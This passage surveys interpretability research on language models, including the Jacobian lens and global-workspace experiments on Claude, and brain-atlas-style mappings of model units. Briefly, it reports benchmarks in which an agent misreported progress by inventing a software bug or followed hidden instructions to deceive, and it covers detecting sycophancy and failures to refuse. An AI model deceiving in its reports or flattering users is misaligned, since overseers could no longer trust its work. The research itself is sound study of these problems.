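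Attribution graphs are poor at predicting what a model will do on new inputs, except in narrow tasks such as addition, because each graph explains an answer the model has already given. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that it isn't dangerous, since they could easily have missed a problem.

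## Experiments on the concepts a model can report

An attribution graph explains a single answer, and a researcher still has to interpret its features. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that applies the same calculation to every prompt and gives its results as words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to make the most developed experimental case so far for a higher-level description of a language model. They propose that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing that does not need them.

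The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which all the other processes can read. Speech is one of those processes, so people can report what is in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that a model could put into words, then tested whether those representations had the other properties of a workspace.

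### Three ways to read a layer as words

A transformer scores possible next tokens by multiplying its last layer's vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may store the same concept in different coordinates. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "the". If an early layer stores "spider" as (1, 0) and later layers change it to (0, 1), the logit lens decodes the early activation as "the".

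The tuned lens corrects for this by training a map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. But such a map tends to give the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was Mars, and found that the tuned lens read "red" from about a third of the way through the model.

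The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures the effect of the later layers instead of training a map to predict the output. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: each entry gives the change in one output number for a small change in one input number. Here the input is h_ℓ,t, the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The output is the last layer's residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The team averages these tables over all such pairs of positions and over a thousand prompts similar to the model's training text:

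J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h, the lens replaces all the later layers with that matrix and then finishes as the model would:

readout(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the two-number network, J would swap the two numbers, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the readout would be "spider". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that softmax preserves the order of the scores and that the rescaling divides them all by the same number. A token's rank therefore depends only on the product of h with one fixed vector for that token, its J-lens vector.

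Averaging over contexts separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small push along some direction changes the score of "spider" by 1, 1, 2 and 0 in four contexts, and the score of "eight" by 2, −1, 0 and −1. On average, the push raises "spider" by 1 and leaves "eight" unchanged. Someone who saw only the first context, a question about legs, would mistake this for an "eight" direction.

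The average gives some effects much more weight than others. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that sensitivities are largest for a position's effect on its own output and for a few particular positions. It proposes building the lens only from the strongest pairs of positions and treating the rest as noise.

A Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens applies it to a whole activation, so it approximates the later layers only roughly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested this approximation on Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B. Across 39 layers, it matched the model's top prediction 2 percent of the time. It still carried the concept "Italy" from a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", which never names Italy.

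A lens can therefore predict the next token poorly and still detect intermediate steps well. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known, unspoken intermediate concept. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it ranked the intermediate concepts higher than the other two did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two and substantial on the other four. Removing the J-lens's directions also disturbed the model's answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses.

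### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than each activation has numbers, so almost any activation is some combination of J-lens vectors. A researcher therefore learns nothing from finding that an activation is such a combination. In the earlier example, the directions A, B and C are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and every point in the plane is a combination of two of them.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. If the example allowed only one vector, its J-space would be three rays, one along each direction. The point on these rays nearest to the activation (1, 0.3) is (1, 0), which would be its J-space part, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.3).

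The team arrived at the figure of 25 by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction until the next one helped less than random directions did. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Those vectors accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions explained.

### Exchanging one concept for another

In the simplest experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the readout. They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations, leaving everything outside those two directions the same. For example, if the amounts were 3 and 0.5, they became 0.5 and 3. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

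This result is not very surprising, since the lens is built from effects on output words. More surprisingly, the same exchange also changes steps the model never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout partway through. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the exchange produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

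Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point. If the exchange worked only because the "spider" vector contains some "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

Replacing one concept can also change the answers to several questions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. The paper argues that the answers must draw on one shared representation of the country, because editing one of several copies could have changed only one answer.

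The exchange was less reliable on average than in this example. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were most common where the original concept was weak in the readout. For numbers, they could not tell whether the model computes outside the J-space or represents numbers in a way the vectors for number words do not capture.

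### Splitting a concept into two parts

These exchanges all use J-lens vectors, so they don't show whether other representations of the same concept matter less. To find out, the team built concept representations without the lens. For the naming task, they recorded the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For two-step questions, they took a difference of means over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways.

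They then split each representation into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part contained a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance for the naming task and about 10 to 15 percent for the two-step task. Success in the naming task meant the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, while the two-step task required the new answer to be the most likely.

| What the team exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
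|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming experiment scaled every change to the same size, so a weaker change doesn't explain why the remainder failed. In the two-step questions, the remainder alone had a noticeable effect, at 28 percent. But most of that effect disappeared when the team held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space.

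### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the readout contained "orange" over a range of layers, along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In both cases the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

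The model has limited control over these concepts. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the readout almost as often as telling the model to focus on it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced its appearance in the readout, though calling it irrelevant to the task did.

A further experiment suggests that such instructions change the J-space more than they change the rest of the model's activity. The team showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the readout, but the output of a Python-code probe without its J-space part barely changed, whereas real Python code changed it strongly. The team found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

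### Tasks that do not use the J-space

If the J-space is a workspace rather than a record of everything in the text, some tasks should not need it. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout in all of these tasks, so its presence alone did not show whether the model was using it.

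Counting characters gave a different pattern. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks. In all eleven passages, the model evidently had the count but put it into the J-space only when a question required it.

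The team also tried removing most of the J-space by deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position in a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output words, since deleting those might simply have stopped it from saying the answer. The strongest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected.

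Removing the J-space hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, probably because written steps do not have to stay in the J-space. This limits the claim that removing the J-space removes reasoning, since a model that can write down its steps keeps much of its ability to reason.

### Where the workspace is and how much it holds

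Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38 and 92 on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. The readouts are mostly noise before that range and switch to the next word after it. In the copying task, for instance, the readouts in the last layers changed from "orange" to "edly", the end of "crookedly".

Most of the evidence for these boundaries comes from the lens, so the early noise could be a fault of the lens. To test this without the lens, the team mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The model's processing does change at that depth, though this does not prove that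 earlier layers contain nothing the model could report.

The figure of 25 active vectors overstates the number of separate ideas. As the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the readout at any time across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were related, nearly the whole list appeared by the time the model had read the first few. The model was apparently using many vectors to represent the category.

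A workspace also has to pass its contents on. In this band, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The team found attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. To test these heads, the team added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read a question about whether it could detect an injected thought. When the team silenced such heads, amounting to 1 percent of those in the band, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 percent. Silencing random heads did not reduce it. Silencing the copying heads changed the model's top prediction on ordinary text at only 5 percent of positions.

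### Limits and counterexamples

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it appears in the readout as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which builds a vector for a longer word from passages that lead up to it. It handled long words better, but like the tuned lens it sometimes showed the answer instead of the steps leading to it. Some readouts also make no sense to anyone, and the team does not know whether these are noise or concepts that people fail to recognise.

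A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. The words "dog", "man" and "bite" don't show who bit whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the workspace contains these roles. Its interventions did not change how the models assigned concepts to roles, though control interventions showed that the method could detect such a change. Steering along the same directions did change what two of three models said about roles. So the workspace, as the J-lens describes it, may influence what a model says about who did what without being where the model works that out.

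*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct challenge. It split activations into a J-space part and a remainder, in a task that required a model to combine evidence. The model's normal acceptance rate was 46.7 percent. Exchanging only the J-space part left the rate between 45 and 46.7 percent, whether the split allowed 5 vectors or 200, while exchanging only the remainder reduced it to zero. This is the reverse of the result for two-step questions. A random change of the same size to the remainder reduced the rate only to 35 percent, so the effect depended on the direction of the change.

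Whether this result refutes the workspace account depends on what counts as automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. Under that definition, combining evidence in this task was automatic, and no result could contradict the account. The account can be tested only if someone classifies a task as automatic or not before running the experiment, and the team says it cannot yet do this for an arbitrary task.

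### Two neuroscientists respond

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory. In that version, neurons with long connections spread a selected piece of information across the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see several close matches with the brain: the contents are reportable, few at a time, widely broadcast and useful for many tasks, while routine processing goes on elsewhere. They find it striking that this division emerged from training without anyone designing it.

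Dehaene and Naccache were less convinced about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. They proposed showing the model stimuli of graded strength and looking for a threshold. After they wrote their first draft, Anthropic added the experiment with mixed countries, which found a sharp switch, and a test of competing tasks. In that test, two concepts shared a token position about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and the answer to a silent calculation rarely did. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity, but note that the limits may differ from those in people.

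The brain also probably has dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Brain activity continues in loops without input, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass. Claude has no body, and conversations do not change its connections, so it forms no lasting memory of them.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed four kinds of test borrowed from research on people and animals:

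- In the local-global test, a sequence such as AAAAB has an overall pattern that conflicts with the simple expectation that A follows A. In people, only the overall pattern requires consciousness.
- Trace conditioning tests whether a subject can link two events across a gap. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space harms the link across longer gaps but not between neighbouring words.
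- The inclusion/exclusion test asks for a concept that a passage implies, or for anything except that concept. In 63 such cases, removing the concept from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming it but made failures to avoid it about five times as common.
- Tests of error monitoring would check whether the J-space represents confidence and mistakes. When the team told Claude not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the readout in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent in the model before its training as an assistant. The team has not shown that the failure, and not the instruction itself, caused this.

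The two neuroscientists worked with Anthropic while the study was still changing, and the study tests a theory they helped create. Their commentary therefore improved the experiments but is not an independent check on them.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic released its code and worked with Neuronpedia to set up a demonstration on open models, so others could test the lens within days. *J-Space* (2026) tried it on Google's Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first in the readout from layer 22 to layer 24. The logit lens showed relevant words such as "spider" only after layer 26. The test used one prompt and no interventions, so it confirms the readout but not the causal claims.

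Wang and Reid repeated the readouts and interventions, with Qwen3.6-27B as the standard model for comparison. On one demonstration prompt, unspoken concepts were absent from Qwen's J-space before layer 20 of 64 and appeared throughout layers 24 to 48. This band began about a third of the way through the model, as it does in Claude.

Wang and Reid mainly asked whether looping changes the workspace, which bears on the difference between transformers and brains. They tested two models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in this experiment. They found workspace-like content in both models, and intervening on it could change the models' outputs in the predicted ways, but the interventions had to account for the loops. Ouro rebuilt its content in each loop, so a change had to cover all the remaining loops.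 In Huginn, a change lasted for only about two repetitions.

Huginn also fits the account only partly. It could report concepts it had computed itself 98 percent of the time, but it could report none of the 97 concepts the researchers injected. Swapping the unspoken step changed its answer on only 5 of 90 two-step questions. Loops are therefore compatible with a workspace, but they do not guarantee one with all the properties found in Claude.

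### Function and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for report, reasoning and control, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a state. The experiments concern access consciousness. They show that some representations in Claude have several of the functions the theory assigns to conscious information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

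In one experiment, the team removed part of the J-space while Claude described its own stream of consciousness. The text stayed fluent but became more mechanical and contained much less language about experience. The same happened when Claude described how another person felt on opening a letter. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, and the result does not show that Claude's descriptions of itself are true.

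Dehaene and Naccache think that Claude meets their criterion of global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring. They expect the separate question of experience to disappear once scientists have explained the functions in enough detail. That is a philosophical position, and someone could reject it while accepting every experiment.

### How the lens does on the five requirements

The causal evidence is the strongest. As in the Dallas experiments, exchanging one concept for another makes the model give the specific answer that the new concept implies, and splitting the concepts shows which part of the representation matters. But at normal strength, the exchange for flexible use failed in more than half of the trials.

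The lens is also easy to read. Its labels come from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to collect examples or train a second model to write descriptions. However, a reader still has to interpret a list of separate words, and may see connections between them that are not in the model's computation.

The lens has low coverage, partly by design. It leaves out most of the variance in activations, the first third of the layers, concepts without a one-token name, and all processing that the model cannot put into words. A map of the J-space would resemble a brain map that showed only what a person could talk about.

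The J-lens looks more repeatable than sparse autoencoders because its calculation has no random start. With ten prompts, it already beat the other two lenses, and the remaining 990 improved it modestly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree in this space approximately up to a rotation, so concepts have similar relations to one another even though their coordinates differ. But conclusions can depend on how researchers use the lens. Wang and Reid found that two of their results disappeared when they replaced a simple list of top words with a sparse decomposition. In another test, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

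The strength of a concept in the readout predicts fairly well whether exchanging it will work, but nobody can yet predict which new tasks will use the J-space. One risky prediction about training follows from the account. If a model reasons with the concepts it is disposed to mention, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change its behavior when it is left uninterrupted.

Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when a user interrupted it during a task and asked it to. They tested it without interruptions on 27 long transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. The score for dishonesty in its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second benchmark, which gave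 the model roles with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23.

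## Atlases of whole models built with methods from brain imaging

The J-lens shows only concepts that a model could put into words. Other researchers have tried to map whole models by sorting neurons, features or attention heads into groups that respond to the same kinds of task, much as brain researchers sort voxels into parcels. These atlases come closest to a literal functional MRI. They are much easier to read than a list of features, but different atlases use different units, and it is unclear whether they find the same regions.

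### Localizers for language, reasoning and other minds

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models the test that brain researchers use to find the language network. Each model read 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. The team recorded every number in the output of every layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 such units. Each unit then got a t-value:

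t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/240 + s₀²/240)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. If a unit averages 0.5 for sentences and 0.2 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, t is about 3.3. The team calls the units with the highest t-values, usually the top 1 percent, the model's language network.

The team then set these units to zero in ten models. With these units silenced, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence normally when the team silenced an equal number of random units instead. Silencing only the top 0.125 percent lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Like the language network in people, the units also responded most to sentences, less to scrambled real words and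 grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words.

The results for reasoning and social thinking were much weaker. The team looked for units involved in effortful reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, a contrast that engages the network for demanding tasks in people. It looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. Silencing the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), a short announcement from the Swiss university behind much of the work, lists all three networks as found without mentioning the difference.

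*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, casts doubt even on the positive cases. The researchers tested the reasoning and theory-of-mind localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Silencing the most active 1 percent of units did not harm performance significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics benchmark, silencing the least active units did the most harm. Silencing units from the arithmetic localizer affected performance on theory-of-mind questions more than silencing units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

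Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also object to the language result. A few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them can ruin a model's overall performance. If the localizer selected these outliers, silencing them would look like damage to language specifically. The t-value partly guards against this, because it stays the same when all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20. But random sets of units would rarely include the outliers, so silencing other units with equally large activations would be a fairer control.

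Hanna and colleagues instead found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and five need knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for two form tasks and 0.11 for a form task and a reasoning task, so by this measure the models have no single language network. But a circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed reasoning tasks, which suggests that the form tasks share some mechanisms. Some of these mechanisms may handle grammatical agreement, since *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports units shared across types of agreement.

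### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

The clearest evidence for separate regions comes from a study that selected neurons by their effect instead of their activity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran 46 tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Every problem has a slightly altered version with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each MLP neuron, the team estimated

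effect = (difference in activation between the versions) × (sensitivity of the answer to the neuron)

If a neuron's activation changes from 2 to 5, and each unit of activation shifts the answer's score by 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The team kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task and compared the lists.

The important neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0 percent when they came from different domains. If each task's neurons were chosen at random from the whole model, the overlap would be 0.1 percent or less. The domains are therefore fairly distinct but far from independent, and most of the important neurons differ even between tasks in the same domain.

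To test the estimates, the team replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from the altered problem and measured accuracy on another task. The drops, in percentage points, were:

| Domain of the silenced neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
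| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The averages are 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers it to 19.1. Each pair of domains still shows a double dissociation on average, which the localizers could not show.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the overlap might reflect the subject of the problems instead of the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. It separated only language from everything else. This may be because GPT-2 represents the words less precisely than larger models do, but direct controls for similarity of meaning also suggested that shared subject matter doesn't explain the overlap.

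These results conflict with the localizer study on one point. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't understand a question, and so fails any task given in words. In the larger study, silencing language neurons hardly affected reasoning. The results likely differ because the teams chose their units differently, and so probably mapped different language regions. Neurons that decide between "is" and "are" should be a much narrower group than units that respond to sentences in general.

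### A parcellation by hand

Han and colleagues chose their four domains in advance. When they let a program cluster the tasks by overlap, it largely recovered the same domains (an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but it could not have found a fifth domain that no task represented. A parcellation starts from the other end and groups units by their responses. Suppose a researcher has measured the average activation of six features on four tasks:

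| Feature | Sums | Logic puzzles | False-belief stories | Naming emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| F2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| F3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| F4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| F5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| F6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

F1 and F2 prefer the same tasks, although F1 is more active overall. To compare their preferences, she subtracts each feature's own average. F1 averages 5, so its row becomes (4, 2, −4, −2). F2 averages 3, so its row becomes (2, 1, −2, −1). She then calculates the correlation between each pair of rows:

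r = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / √(sum of squares in one row × sum of squares in the other)

For F1 and F2, the products add up to 8 + 2 + 8 + 2 = 20 and the sums of squares are 40 and 10, so the correlation is 20/√(40 × 10) = 1. The correlation is 0.9 for F3 and F4, and 0.95 for F5 and F6. All other correlations are below 0.33, so a program that joins the most similar features first produces three parcels: F1 with F2, F3 with F4, and F5 with F6.

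Next she has to name the parcels. "Formal reasoning" fits F1 and F2, and "social reasoning" fits F3 and F4. F5 and F6 respond mainly to sums and false-belief stories. She might call this parcel "keeping track of objects", but if only those two kinds of prompt contain question marks, it could simply be responding to the question marks. She would need new prompts and interventions to tell which explanation is right.

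The result also depends on the number of parcels and the tasks she chooses, neither of which comes from the model. With two parcels instead of three, F5 and F6 join the social parcel by a narrow margin. If she had tested only sums and logic puzzles, every feature except F3 would have had the same profile.

### The 270 parcels of NeuroCogMap

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* describes an atlas that groups features from sparse autoencoders into parcels, mainly in Google's Gemma2-2B. Any such atlas depends on which autoencoder is used, since another would produce different features to group. The team tried 10 to 300 parcels and scored each atlas on the quality of the clusters, the quality of their descriptions and how little their functions overlapped. The score peaked at 270 parcels, close to the upper end of the range.

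The texts that most activated a parcel had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.433 to the texts for other parcels. The reported test statistic is the largest possible for 270 parcels, so in every parcel the texts were more similar to one another than to the texts for other parcels. Some of this difference probably arises because the method groups features that respond to the same datasets, and texts from one dataset tend to be alike.

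In a harder test, the team generated a description of each parcel's function from its activations and used the descriptions to predict how parcel activations would rank on held-out examples. The descriptions did better than random clusters, single neurons or keywords. In a separate experiment with 100 examples per parcel, changing a parcel's activations shifted the output in the direction its description implied, though the success rate varied between parcels.

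The team also matched parcels across Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B. Matched parcels had more similar activity than random ones and more often had similar functions. Choosing each parcel's best match raises the similarity by itself, so the comparison with random parcels matters more than the size of any correlation.

### Which parts of the hierarchy were found

Above the parcels, *NeuroCogMap* has a layer of capabilities, such as verification and causal reasoning, and above those a four-level hierarchy of perception, representation, abstraction and application. Only the parcels came from clustering. The team collected the capabilities and their test datasets from the research literature, and based the four levels on Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills used in education.

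The study offers two kinds of evidence for the hierarchy. One is that parcels assigned to a level resembled that level's description more than the descriptions of other levels. But the study had already used similarity of meaning to help assign parcels to capabilities, so this test is partly circular.

The other evidence comes from training new models on artificial problems. Adding simple retrieval exercises improved two-step reasoning more than adding the same number of reasoning problems did. This is good evidence that simple skills help a model learn harder ones, but it does not show that Gemma arranges its parcels in four levels. The parcels may be a finding about the model, but the hierarchy comes mostly from the team's own classification scheme.

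### Using the parcels to find failures

The atlas is more informative when the team compares good and bad answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, parcels for checking facts were more active in true answers, while a parcel called "Country Identification" was more active in false ones. On NQ-Open, which asks plain factual questions, the same "Country Identification" parcel was more active in true answers, by almost the same amount. High activity in one parcel is therefore not a general sign of hallucination (a confident false answer).

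A detector that combined parcels, capabilities and connections averaged an AUROC of 0.681 on Gemma2-2B and 0.840 on Gemma2-9B-IT across six datasets. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both results beat the other methods in the study, but the score for the smaller model is too low for the detector to be very useful alone.

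The AUROC for failures to refuse harmful requests was about 0.99 in both models. Refusals coincided with activity in a parcel called "Legal-Moral Evaluation", and failures with activity in parcels for concrete actions. Steering the parcels raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 38.3 to 98.6 percent. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so this gain alone does not show that the model still answered harmless requests. The team groups sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, with refusal failure. Both involved larger changes in parcels for controlling behaviour than in parcels for representing facts.

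### Networks of units that are active together

An atlas can be built without tasks. Brain researchers often scan people at rest and look for regions whose activity rises and falls together. *FNF* used a similar approach with ten passages of Wikipedia text, recording a layer's output at every token and applying independent component analysis. This method treats the recordings as mixtures of hidden signals and looks for signals that are as independent of one another as possible. It can be used in the same way to separate voices in a room recorded by several microphones. The units that contribute most to one signal form a network. Unlike in a parcellation, one unit can belong to several networks.

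*FNF* set the number of networks at 64 per model and compared the activity of every network in one model with that of every network in another, which gives 4,096 pairs. The best pair had a rank correlation of 0.95 for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 0.96 for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Models from different families showed no such consistent match. This helps with detecting copied models, which is the paper's purpose, but it counts against the idea that these networks are general functions. The networks also have no labels.

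In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) mapped attention heads. They calculated from the weights how strongly each head could feed into later ones, and measured on ordinary text which heads were active together. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so the team first removed the effect of the stream's overall size. They then used a standard program to sort the heads into communities.

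Li and colleagues checked the communities against a published circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit's 26 heads play seven different roles in completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, the communities agreed with these roles at 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for a network with random weights and about 0.17 for shuffled role labels, the stricter comparison. The communities therefore recovered part of the circuit without any information about the task.

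Potential connections between heads poorly predicted which heads were active together. Across whole models, the correlation was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, zero in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, although it reached 0.40 in Pythia-160M's early layers. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same numbers of layers and heads, yet their maps looked very different. The method also leaves out the MLPs, which contain all the neurons that Han and colleagues studied.

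### Modules that no neuron belongs to

A map of whole units can miss a module that is spread across all of them. For example, the earlier network with two neurons stores two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Silencing either neuron halves the reading of both features, so a researcher would conclude that neither neuron is specialised. Removing everything along (0.71, 0.71) instead eliminates one feature and leaves the other intact.

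In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such directions in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They removed each part and scored how selectively this harmed one of two unrelated tasks. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after the best rotation and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. In another type, with a different activation function, groups of neurons scored 0.59 without any transformation.

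In language models, Saha and colleagues looked for one set of directions for grammar and another for meaning. Sentences close together along the grammar directions tended to share a sentence structure, and sentences close together along the meaning directions tended to be paraphrases. Groups of neurons separated the two much less well. The result shows that one can read grammar and meaning separately, but the team did not remove these directions from the models, so it does not show whether the models also compute them separately.

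This does not contradict the division into four domains, since broad kinds of task may use mostly different neurons while finer categories, such as grammar and meaning, share them. The models here were also much smaller, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, compared with at least 24 billion in the study of domains.

### Comparing the atlases

| Study | Units | Basis for grouping | Result |
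|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Numbers in each layer's output | Contrast between two tasks | A language network in every model, others in some |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Effect on the answer | Four domains |
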